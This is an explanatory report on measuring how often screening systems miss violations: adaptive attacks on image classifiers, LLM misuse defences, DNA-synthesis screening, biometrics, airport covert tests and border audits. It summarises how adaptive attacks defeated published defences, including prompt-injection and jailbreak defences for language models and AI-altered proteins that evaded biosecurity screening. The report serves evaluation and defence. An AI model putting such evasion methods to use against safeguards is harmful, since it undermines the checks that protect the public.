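Most of the evidence about bad searches comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker takes a picture that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a change that is too small for people to notice but makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. A fall in this figure corresponds to a rise in the miss rate.

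Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on the same flawed effect, and the team defeated six of those completely and one partly.

Researchers responded by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences, which almost none of them did in 2017 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all 13 recent defences they attacked, most of which had already been through such a test. The table gives examples from both studies.

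| Defence | Figure its developers reported | Figure under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture (2018) | 32.8% accuracy | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model (2018) | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Encoding pixel values differently, plus training on attacked pictures (2018) | 80% accuracy | 30% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, plus training on attacked pictures (2020) | 50% accuracy | 0.16% |
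| Detecting attacked pictures by adding noise (2020) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |

In the third row, adding the new encoding made the classifier easier to fool. Training on attacked pictures without the encoding gives a higher accuracy, about 50 percent.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they picked, but they picked them to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. They published the result for every defence, and the developers of 12 agreed that the attacks worked. The developers of the other didn't reply to their first message. The nine defences from 2018 are closer to a fair sample, because they were the conference's defences that claimed to withstand attackers with full access but offered no mathematical proof. The two of those nine that withstood the attacks both trained the classifier on attacked pictures, and one had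 claimed only 16 percent accuracy.

### Errors that made weak tests look strong

The seven flawed defences from 2018 interfered with the gradients that standard attacks follow. Some made the gradient random, and others made it useless or removed it. The attacks then failed, and the developers took this as a sign that the defences were strong. But pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the missing gradient or averaging out the randomness.

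Some testers stopped their attacks too early. For the defence in the fourth row, the developers ran attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps, saw that the search was erratic, and switched to averaging over 20,000 random variations of the picture at each step. The defence's accuracy fell from 50 percent to almost zero.

The developers' tests of the noise-based detector in the last row mostly used attacks that other researchers had designed to fool classifiers, not to avoid detectors. Such attacks tend to produce pictures that the classifier labels with unusually high or unusually low confidence, and the detector had learned to spot this. When Tramèr and colleagues produced pictures with an ordinary level of confidence, detection dropped to 17 percent or less. After one more refinement to the attack, it fell to zero, which is below the detector's false alarm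 rate. A baggage scanner could have the same problem if its developers tested it only on weapons hidden in the testers' usual way.

Randomness also made some defences hard to evaluate. The developers of the resizing defence dismissed a test across many random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues then carried one out. Another randomised defence mislabelled the same unaltered picture 5 to 10 percent of the time. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, a test with one attempt per case would measure a miss rate of 5 percent, but somebody who can try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once.

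Testers need few resources to prepare attacks using a substitute model, but even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. They therefore can't disprove a claim that a defence stops at least half of all attacks.

Testers can also understate the miss rate by reporting only the strongest attack. Suppose one attack gets 40 of 100 violations past the classifier and another gets 35 past. The stronger attack alone gives a miss rate of 40 percent, but if the two attacks work on entirely different violations, an attacker who picks the right one each time gets 75 through. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a violation as missed if any attack gets it through. That suits malware, where an attacker can often try again or practise on a copy of the classifier. At a checkpoint where the first failure means arrest, the higher figure is realistic only if the attacker can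 tell beforehand which attack will work.

The checks below can detect several of these errors. They follow the recommendations of Carlini and colleagues, who drew them from mistakes in earlier evaluations.

| Check | Sign that the test is too weak |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps in the attack | The miss rate rises, so the search had not finished |
| Remove the limit on what the attacker may change | The miss rate stays below 100 percent, although the attacker could now submit a harmless case |
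| Compare an attacker who knows everything with one who sees only verdicts | The better-informed attacker does worse |
| Try a large number of random changes | Random changes find misses that the designed attack overlooked |
| Run the attack on a classifier with a known weakness | The attack fails there too |

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a test is sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole list. Developers nevertheless began to treat five of the usual warning signs as a conclusive test for interference with gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs don't cover every case.

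The last check in the table is the most useful, because it measures whether the testers can find attacks that work. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) sets out a routine procedure for it. Researchers alter a defence so that some attacks are certain to succeed, then see whether the evaluators' method finds them. This could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. A scanner manufacturer could do something similar by switching off detection of one kind of knife without telling the test team. If the team doesn't find that gap, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none.

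### Weak tests since 2025, and the case for weaker attackers

The same thing has happened with defences for AI models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences against the misuse or hijacking of language models, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. The figures come from different test sets, so they don't show which defence is best. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's models, treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline and adds attacks that take the deployed defence into account.

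*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that adaptive tests often give the attacker too much information. It examines a published attack in which a hospital employee looks up a patient's record improperly and makes other requests to hide it. When the employee could see the whole week's access log, the improper request escaped detection 77 percent of the time and the covering requests always did. With 30 percent of the log, the improper request escaped detection 70 percent of the time and the covering requests 25 percent. But 30 percent of the log is about 24,700 requests, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of only 140.

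The objection is a good one where attackers must learn from the live system. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap an attacker's computing at a few thousand steps. That seems right for an attacker working privately on a copy of the classifier, but wrong for one who risks a search at every attempt. A test that stopped at 10,000 queries would have missed the 2026 attack on chatbot classifiers, which needed at least 660,000. Whether that matters depends on how soon the operator bans an account. An evaluator can plot one curve for an attacker who knows everything and another for one who knows only what an outsider could plausibly find out. If the two curves are far apart, the operator is relying heavily on secrecy.

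### DNA-synthesis screening as a cycle of test and repair

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order contains a sequence of concern, such as part of a toxin gene. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a fixed test set from current screening recommendations and sent it to the developers of several tools without the answers. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool detected more than 95 percent of the sequences of concern, so each tool's miss rate in the laboratory was below 5 percent.

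In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether someone could use AI design software to alter hazardous proteins so that screening tools would clear them. The tools could not reliably detect the altered versions. The team then worked with tool developers on patches and tested again. An earlier report from the same group, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average detection rate of 97 percent across the tools after patching.

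That is a large improvement, but the 97 percent figure covers only the altered proteins that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep their function. Counting only these makes sense because a harmless variant isn't a violation, but the predictions can wrongly include harmless variants or exclude functional ones. The figure is also an average over tools. Three tools at 99 percent and one at 91 would give 97 percent, and an attacker who knew which company used the weakest tool would face a miss rate of 9 percent instead of 3. Finally, the figure measures performance against the kind of alteration that the patches were meant to catch.

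How the tools perform against the next attack therefore matters more than the 97 percent. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a test of four patched tools against a further variation of the attack. Two detected it robustly without changes, which suggests that their developers had fixed more than the specific weakness they knew about. The other two did better after upgrades. The researchers conclude that the tools work, but that the field urgently needs other approaches to screening because the attacks will keep changing.

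### Why one average hides the worst attack

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether biometric systems detect fakes, calls for reporting the error rate separately for each type of attack. Attackers can choose the type most likely to succeed, so an average over types can understate the error rate when they do.

The biometric test by Biggio and colleagues shows that an average error rate can hide large differences between attacks. Their system compared a person's face and fingerprint with stored records and combined the two scores. At a threshold that accepted 90 percent of genuine users, it accepted only 0.1 percent of impostors who used no fake. It accepted 10 percent of those with a perfect copy of the user's face and about 70 percent of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Many people had believed that an impostor would have to fake both. The team made no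 actual copies but simulated them by giving impostors the genuine user's scores. Real copies are seldom perfect, so the 10 and 70 percent figures may be too high.

Suppose that two laboratories test this system with different mixtures of impostors.

| Type of attempt | Misses in laboratory A | Misses in laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| No fake | 1 of 900 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Copied face | 9 of 90 | 100 of 1,000 |
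| Copied fingerprint | 7 of 10 | 700 of 1,000 |
| All attempts | 17 of 1,000 (1.7%) | 801 of 3,000 (26.7%) |

Both laboratories tested the same system, and their averages differ by a factor of 16 only because they chose different mixtures. A manufacturer could lower its average further by adding more impostors who use no fake, but an impostor with a good copy of the fingerprint would still get in 70 percent of the time.

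Reporting miss rates by type requires enough attempts of each type. Seven misses out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Small samples can also make the worst type look worse than it is. If a laboratory tests ten types with 20 attempts each, and the true miss rate is 10 percent for all of them, there is about a three in four chance that at least one type will show a miss rate of 20 percent or more. Retesting the apparent worst type with fresh attempts would correct this.

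The attack type with the highest miss rate isn't always the most worrying. If a convincing fingerprint copy takes weeks to make and a face copy takes an afternoon, many impostors will choose the face copy even though it succeeds less often. A report should therefore list the time and money each attack type takes next to its miss rate. Its list will still leave out attack types that haven't been invented yet.

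### What the result bounds

The adaptive miss rate is a lower bound on what an attacker with the testers' knowledge and budget can achieve. If testers get 60 of 100 violations past a classifier, such an attacker can do at least about as well, allowing for chance, and a better attack might get 90 through. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while its developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

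An upper bound requires a mathematical proof. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the verdict on a particular case. But Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs usually work only for classifiers designed with them in mind, and that a proof about the cases in a test set doesn't extend to new ones. Both kinds of bound also depend on what the test assumes an attacker can do. A test that allowed spammers to change up to 50 words would not have shown how well the classifier handles spam sent as a picture. Testing the classifier alone also doesn't show whether staff act on its flags, so measuring that requires covert tests in live operation.

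The true miss rate may be lower than the rate measured in an adaptive test, since real attackers may be less capable than the testers and many violators may not adapt at all. The testers decide how many attacks the test contains, so the result is the same whether 1 percent of violators alter what they bring or half of them do.

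## Sending planted test cases through live screening

In a planted test, a tester covertly takes a known violation, such as a mock bomb, through a checkpoint during normal operation and records whether staff stop it. Operating records don't contain the total number of violations, but testers know how many they sent and can calculate the share that was missed. This miss rate covers the whole system, including the machine, the officer who reads its output and the search that follows.

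The miss rate of a whole checkpoint can differ a lot from the classifier's own miss rate. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) describes an undercover agent who set off a metal detector. The screener who then patted him down didn't find the fake explosive taped to his back. A laboratory test of the metal detector would count this as a catch, but the checkpoint missed the device.

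*Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), from the Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA, describes a simulator study in which airport screeners looked at X-ray images of cabin bags. Explosives-detection software drew red frames around anything suspicious, and the screeners decided whether each flagged bag needed a search. In the version of the test closest to the equipment then in use, the software flagged 86 percent of explosives and 20 percent of harmless bags. After so many false alarms, the screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives, which lack a bomb's wires and battery and can look like a harmless lump.

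The software alone missed 14 percent. If screeners act on only half of its correct alarms, the two together miss about 57 percent of bare explosives when screeners notice none of those the software overlooked, and 43 percent when they notice all of them. CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every flagged bag for a search if most alarms are false. Buying more sensitive software might increase the combined miss rate, because extra false alarms would give screeners more reason to ignore the software.

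Testers therefore need to record where each violation got through. One TSA testing office notes details such as the brand of X-ray machine and whether the officer stopped the belt to look at the bag.

### The undercover airport tests of 2015 and 2017

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog, ran the best-known planted tests. Fishel and colleagues reported that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 out of 70 attempts, a miss rate of 96 percent (usually quoted as 95). Government officials confirmed the count to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. The inspector general, Roth (2016), later told Congress that the audit was designed to evaluate the body scanners' automated target recognition software together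 with the screeners, so it partly tested a screening classifier.

With only 70 tests, luck could have affected the result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 88 to 99 percent. If the true rate had been 88 percent, testers would have seen three or fewer catches about one time in 40, and if it had been 99.1 percent, they would have seen three or more about one time in 40. Even the low end of the interval is high, so luck can't explain the result.

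This calculation treats the 70 tests as independent, but tests at the same airport might succeed or fail together because they share staff and machines. If there were about nine tests per airport and results within an airport had a correlation of 0.2, the 70 tests would contain about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the lower end of the interval would fall to about 80 percent. *TSA* (Roth, 2015), the inspector general's testimony on the audit, describes the results as consistent across every airport, so the correction is probably small.

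The same reasoning shows how little a clean result proves. If a checkpoint misses 5 percent of violations, the chance that it catches 60 in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. A perfect score in 60 tests is therefore still just about compatible with a true miss rate of 5 percent. In general, after *n* tests without a miss, the highest miss rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent level is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

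Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 tests without a single miss.

In 2017 the inspector general tested checkpoints again, this time at 20 airports. Testers got through more than 70 percent of the time according to *Failure rate of US airport security screenings is higher than 70%* (Bannister), and around 80 percent of the time according to a source quoted in *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* (Smith, 2017). The official summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017), reports weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures but gives no rate.

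Bannister calls the change since 2015 a dramatic improvement, but the two rounds may have tested different things. Suppose that in both years staff missed 95 percent of items hidden on the body and 60 percent of items in bags. A round that tested only items on the body would give a miss rate of 95 percent, while one split evenly between the two would give 78 percent. The 2015 audit concentrated on body-scanner software, while the 2017 summary refers to checkpoint equipment in general. Screening may well have improved too, but we can't tell how much from the public figures. By June 2019 the TSA had completed only one of the eight recommendations from the 2017 round, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), a statement to Congress on the inspector general's work.

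The usual objection to such high figures is that the testers are unrealistically good, but this doesn't fit the 2015 audit if Roth's account is right. The objection could be fair for the TSA's own undercover testers. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the agency, called them "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could conceal items better than any real terrorist. Roth testified that the 2015 testers were ordinary auditors "without any special knowledge or training". Fishel and colleagues had reported specialist "Red Teams" at dozens of airports, while Roth said the audit covered eight. Roth's office ran the audit, so his version is more likely to be correct. If ordinary auditors could get these results, attackers who studied the checkpoint could presumably do at least as well.

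Both percentages reached the public through people who had seen or heard classified results, so they should be treated with caution, because people are more likely to leak a miss rate of 95 percent than one of 15 percent. But Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that Roth also told Congress the TSA's internal tests had shown similar results, so the 2015 round doesn't seem to have been a fluke. Later rounds have not produced a comparable public figure. For example, HSToday reports that covert tests of checked-baggage screening found weaknesses in staff, procedures and equipment, but the inspector general published neither a rate nor the recommendations.

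### Projected images and the effect of rarity

Covert tests are slow and expensive, so airports also use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. CASRA says this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2 to 4 percent. At 3 percent, a screener gets 300 tests in 10,000 images, more than four times as many as in the whole 2015 audit.

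But the planted item is only a picture, so the test can't show whether the X-ray machine would have produced a clear image of a real weapon, or whether the officer who opened the bag would have found it. The pictures also come from a library, so they don't include a new method of concealment until somebody learns of it and adds it.

Projection also makes screeners encounter threats more often, which affects how well they search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays, and varied how many of the pictures contained a tool.

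| Share of pictures with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 7 percent |
| 10 percent | 16 percent |
| 1 percent | 30 percent |

People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and become more willing to decide that nothing is there. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected a simpler reason for missing rare targets. Volunteers who repeatedly press "no" may press it by mistake and realise too late. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that it persisted in searches more like baggage screening, even when people could correct themselves.

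A study of radiologists suggests that hasty key presses don't fully explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload over several months, so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When radiologists read the same set in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

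Testing screeners on a set where half the bags contain a weapon is therefore likely to give too low a miss rate, even if the weapons and bags are realistic. This affects the people who respond to a classifier's alarms, though not a classifier with a fixed threshold, which gives a bag the same score whatever came before. In CASRA's simulator, about 30 percent of the software's alarms were correct, which implies that roughly 9 percent of the bags contained an explosive. CASRA puts the share at real checkpoints at 1 to 2 percent, including planted items. At 1 percent, only about 4 percent of the same software's alarms would be correct. CASRA found that screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were correct, so at an airport they might dismiss far more than half of them.

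Projection adds threats during normal work, which helps keep screeners alert to the kinds of item in the library, and the measured miss rate reflects that benefit. But the benefit may not extend to items outside the library, which remain extremely rare. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed a mobile game about airport screening and found that players were much worse at finding the rarest types of item than common ones.

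Covert tests barely change how rarely screeners encounter a threat. The TSA ran about 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017, and Roth put its traffic at more than 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015. Together, these figures imply roughly one test for every 55,000 passengers.

### Volunteers on a police watchlist

Police use live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people they want to find. Here a violation is a person on the watchlist, and a miss is a violation who walks past the camera without triggering an alert. To count misses, testers add volunteers to the watchlist and have them walk past the camera.

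The UK's National Physical Laboratory used this method for a 2023 report on the facial recognition software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. About 400 volunteers walked past the cameras among members of the public during police deployments. At the threshold the report recommended, the software missed 11 percent of the volunteers. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 people on it.

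The 11 percent applies to people who, like the volunteers, make no effort to avoid recognition. A wanted person might cover their face or notice the police signs and take another street. The test also covered only the software, so it doesn't show how often officers would have failed to stop somebody after a correct alert.

In its routine reporting on deployments for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police listed more than three million scanned faces, 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and 962 arrests. The false alarm rate was about one in 300,000, but, as with the subway scanners, the miss rate can't be calculated from these counts. If the software still missed 11 percent of the people on the watchlist who walked past, the 2,067 correct alerts would suggest that it missed about 255 others. At a miss rate of 50 percent, the number would be 2,067. A force that reports only false alerts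 can also improve its figures by raising the alert threshold, which lets more wanted people through.

### When staff know that a test is under way

A planted test works only if staff treat it like any other case. In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests that TSA staff were running at their own airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. The TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated how well screeners performed, partly because local teams had trouble keeping their tests secret.

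The agency then sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* compared the two sets of results for three six-month periods, from fiscal year 2017 to the first half of 2018. For checked baggage, the two detection rates were close enough to meet the TSA's standard. At passenger checkpoints, headquarters teams measured lower detection rates in all three periods, each time by more than the standard allowed.

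Screeners passed every local test GAO's auditors watched, but failed many of the headquarters tests. The auditors saw some likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, as he routinely did. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag.

If screeners recognise a share *w* of the tests and always catch those, and they miss a share *m* of the rest, then

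miss rate in the tests = (1 − *w*) × *m*.

The real rates are classified, but suppose headquarters teams measured a miss rate of 50 percent and local teams 30 percent. If the items were equally hard to find and staff recognised none of the headquarters teams, they must have recognised at least 40 percent of the local tests. The share would be higher if they had also recognised some of the headquarters tests. But easier items could explain part of the gap. About 80 local teams built their own mock devices, partly from materials they bought themselves, and GAO notes that such differences can make an item easier or harder to detect.

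Running more tests doesn't solve this. With 12,000 tests, the margin of error from chance is less than one percentage point, but the result can still be 20 points too low. The TSA nevertheless reported the local teams' detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. In October 2018 the agency told the office that it was reviewing the quality of those results and expected to develop new measures by fiscal year 2020.

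In fiscal year 2018, the TSA also began to judge its airport directors partly on whether the results of local tests agreed with those of headquarters tests. A director can bring the results closer by keeping local tests secret, but could also do so by telling staff when the headquarters team arrives.

The agency's other testing office took more precautions. It picked airports at random and told the local director only just before the tests began. It tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because once one checkpoint knows about a test, nothing reliably stops the news from spreading. It also discarded results from officers it had already tested with the same item, and required a confidence interval for every detection rate. In one series, it tried 280 times to get a certain type of assembled explosive device through in carry-on bags, which is enough to estimate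 a miss rate to within about six percentage points if the tests are independent.

### Old tactics, and tests that nobody adds up

Testers learn little from a secret test if they plant the wrong things. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that involved the dedicated PreCheck lanes, where approved passengers go through lighter screening. Only one of the 30 scenarios in the 2017 airport testing programme used such a lane. GAO found that the items planted at checkpoints didn't reflect the threats in the assessment either. Officials said they relied mainly on professional judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. That is a sensible way to decide what to teach screeners, but an attacker would be more interested in the lane with lighter screening.

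The office with the stricter precautions based its scenarios on current intelligence, which is better, but intelligence mostly covers methods that somebody has already planned or tried. Tests that imitate an adaptive attacker are harder to design, because testers have to repeat one method many times to measure its miss rate precisely, while an attacker would switch as soon as another method looked more promising. Testers could do both by first trying a variety of methods, then repeating the most successful one at airports that haven't seen it, in case its early success was luck.

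Some agencies also fail to analyse the tests they run. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) examined 213 covert tests that CBP conducted at US land border crossings in fiscal years 2013 to 2018. CBP included 78 of them in comprehensive assessments, which look for weaknesses and trends across crossings. For the other 135, it only summarised what happened at the individual crossing. The actual results are secret, but the last column of the table shows how high the miss rate could plausibly be even if CBP had caught every planted case of that type.

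| Tests left out of any comprehensive assessment | Number | Highest plausible miss rate if all were caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent documents and impostors | 72 | 4 percent |
| Contraband for dogs to find | 34 | 8 percent |
| Agricultural and biological agents | 11 | 24 percent |
| Radiation detection | 7 | 35 percent |
| Response by counterterrorism teams | 7 | 35 percent |
| Contraband for scanners to find | 6 | 39 percent |

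(The numbers add up to 137 because two tests belong to two types.)

CBP officials said that there were too few tests of some types to analyse. Seven tests, for example, are too few to estimate an error rate well, even with a perfect score. CBP could address this by running more tests or combining results from several years, and the problem doesn't apply to the 72 document tests. For those, officials said that they had already done an assessment in 2013 and that later tests had produced no new findings. GAO replied that the reasons for failures might have changed along with technology, training, staff and threats. In January 2022 CBP adopted a policy that calls for an annual report on its covert tests, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

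### Whether to publish the results

Detailed results of a planted test show which methods get past screening, so there is a strong case for keeping them secret until the agency has fixed those weaknesses. Even Roth, who accused the TSA of sweeping its problems under the rug, testified that it "justifiably" classified the results of his tests.

Publishing the overall miss rate could also help an attacker. News that testers got through 95 percent of the time might reassure someone who would otherwise not have attacked, much as a successful probe does in Martonosi and Barnett's model. This argument for secrecy is strongest when screening is worst, which is also when the public and Congress have the most reason to want the figure.

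The researchers who tested the Rapiscan body scanner argued that secrecy had contributed to its weaknesses. According to *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners* (Patringenaru, 2014), they said the designers seemed to have assumed that attackers couldn't get a machine to practise on, although the team had obtained one. One of the researchers, Hovav Shacham, called for "rigorous, public, independent testing" to replace or supplement secret tests.

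The researchers' experience is good evidence that outsiders should test equipment before an agency relies on it, because they may try attacks that the designers ruled out. It is weaker evidence for publishing the results of covert tests at working checkpoints, where an attacker could use a newly revealed weakness the next day. The researchers told the government and the manufacturer about three months before presenting their findings. Airports had stopped using the scanner by then, although some of the machines were going to jails and courthouses.

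Auditors can also publish their judgement of the tests without the results. GAO left detection rates out of its report on the TSA but did disclose that local teams' figures for checkpoints were too high. An agency could publish the number of tests, how it chose the airports and whether an independent team ran the tests, without revealing which methods succeeded.

Secrecy can also keep results from the people who need to act on them. On 8 July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. In covert tests, the inspector general found that many body scanners couldn't effectively detect threats in shoes, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. He sent Secretary Kristi Noem an urgent letter on 26 August, seven weeks after the change.

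CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department made a key finding top secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The inspector general asked the department to lift the restriction so that his office could discuss the problem with the TSA, which had to fix it. In March 2026 he wrote that he had received no evidence of corrective action, although Noem had testified that the department had carried out all of his recommendations. Senator Tammy Duckworth's press release *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy* says the TSA's acting head testified that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with it. Both accounts could be true if the final report left out the restricted finding.

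The shoes-on policy was still in force in November 2026, when Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that it had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*). A congressman who had seen a classified briefing disagreed. Without a published miss rate, the public cannot tell who is right.

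## Searching a random sample of those the classifier cleared

Planted tests measure how often a checkpoint misses violations that testers chose. To estimate how many real violations get through, an agency can run a random audit, in which officers thoroughly search a random sample of cleared cases, whether or not they look suspicious.

Operational records omit most misses because nobody looks for them. An audit finds some that would otherwise never have come to light. It also records the searches that found nothing, so the agency knows how many cleared cases each finding represents.

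Learning to fool the classifier doesn't help a violator avoid a random audit of cleared cases. If the agency audits one cleared case in ten, a smuggler who scores just below the threshold is as likely to be searched as one who scores zero. In the earlier example, where 400 of 1,000 violators learned to evade the classifier, the measured miss rate barely changed, but auditing at that rate would have found about 10 misses before they learned and about 42 afterward.

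### From five findings to 500 misses

CBP has used this method at US border crossings in a programme called Compliance Examination, or COMPEX. In its 2019 review, GAO describes how the programme works for private vehicles. A computer picks vehicles at random from those that officers have cleared, and officers put each one through a standard series of checks. CBP then estimates

total violations = violations caught + (violation rate in the audit × number cleared).

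The interception rate is the number of violations caught divided by this total.

Suppose officers at a crossing catch 100 violations in a year and clear 1,000,000 vehicles. They audit 10,000 of the cleared vehicles and find five violations. That is a rate of one in 2,000, which implies 500 misses among all the cleared vehicles. The officers therefore caught 100 of 600 violations, an interception rate of 17 percent.

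With only five findings, chance has a large effect on the estimate. Under the Poisson model, the usual one for rare events, the 95 percent range for the long-run average is 1.6 to 11.7 findings per audit of this size. That puts the number of misses between about 160 and 1,170, and the interception rate between about 8 and 38 percent.

Even this rough estimate is much better than one based on the agency's records. If one in 20 of the 500 misses were later discovered, the agency would have 25 confirmed misses on record and would calculate a miss rate of 25/125, or 20 percent. The audit's estimate is 83 percent, with a lower bound of about 62 percent.

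### COMPEX and INTEX in fiscal year 2000

The US Customs Service started COMPEX in 1995, before CBP existed. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) followed in fiscal year 1998 with a pilot, Inspections Traveler Examination (INTEX), to look for people who had no right to enter the country. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) gives both agencies' estimates for fiscal year 2000.

| | Land ports | Airports |
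|---|---|---|
| COMPEX: share of serious violations caught | 15.3 percent | 20.4 percent |
| INTEX: share of inadmissible people stopped | 20.3 percent | 42.4 percent |

Between five and six serious violations got through the land ports for every one that officers caught, by the COMPEX estimates. Officers still chose whom to search far better than chance, since Customs also estimated that targeted inspections at land ports were 12.6 times as effective as random ones. If that refers to violations found per search, officers were searching only a little over 1 percent of travellers. Searching 1.2 percent of travellers at 12.6 times the random success rate would catch about 15 percent of violations, or one for every five to six missed.

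GAO's auditors visited two ports in 2001, Los Angeles International Airport and the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, and found the samples weren't properly random. COMPEX left out pedestrians and buses at San Ysidro, about a third of the travellers there. A Los Angeles airport inspector watching two lines of passengers said he always chose from the same one. INTEX covered only one of the airport's four international terminals. At San Ysidro it didn't run on Sundays or holidays, and an inspector there ignored the time and lane the computer had assigned. He told the auditors he hadn't received formal training or the manual.

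Gaps like these give violators at a border a way to avoid the audit, though they might do little harm in a survey of people with nothing to hide. Smugglers could have learned which line to stand in by watching the arrivals hall, but GAO doesn't report that any did.

The auditors also doubted that the searches were thorough. They saw inspectors look only briefly at a vehicle chosen for COMPEX, apparently without interviewing the occupants or checking the computer records, both of which were mandatory. Cursory searches miss violations, which makes the interception rate look too high. The gaps in the sample could have biased the estimate in either direction, so if 15.3 percent is wrong, it is probably too high. GAO concluded only that the statistics might be unreliable, and warned that two ports might not represent the whole country.

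INTEX was also too small. It examined five travellers a day at a large port, or at most about 1,800 a year, while COMPEX sampled about 12,000 a year at each busy port. If one cleared traveller in 1,000 was inadmissible, INTEX would have found fewer than two a year at a large port. No port completed all its scheduled inspections, and San Juan, Puerto Rico, completed only 45 percent in fiscal year 1999. INS also hadn't chosen the ports at random, so it couldn't apply the results to the rest of the country. It suspended INTEX in 2001 and then ended it.

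### What is public about COMPEX now

By fiscal year 2012, COMPEX had grown to more than 640,000 random examinations a year, 456,000 of them of vehicles, according to a Congressional Research Service report (Seghetti 2014). A computer picked the vehicles, but managers and senior officers still chose the air passengers by hand. Ports reportedly suspended the audits at times to speed up processing, so the sample would miss whatever passed through at the busiest hours.

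CBP treats the detailed results as secret. According to GAO, it publishes a compliance rate, the estimated share of private vehicles whose occupants obey all the relevant laws, which was over 99 percent in every year from fiscal 2015 to 2018. But the compliance rate doesn't measure how well officers screen. In the worked example, 600 of about 1,000,000 vehicles carry a violation, so the compliance rate is 99.94 percent whether officers catch all 600 violations or none.

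The interception rate would answer the question, but GAO had to leave it out of its public report. GAO did disclose that CBP's target was lower than the rate CBP reported in each of those four years, so the rate could have fallen and still met the target. CBP agreed to set a more ambitious target and, according to GAO, estimated in August 2025 that it would do so by the beginning of 2028.

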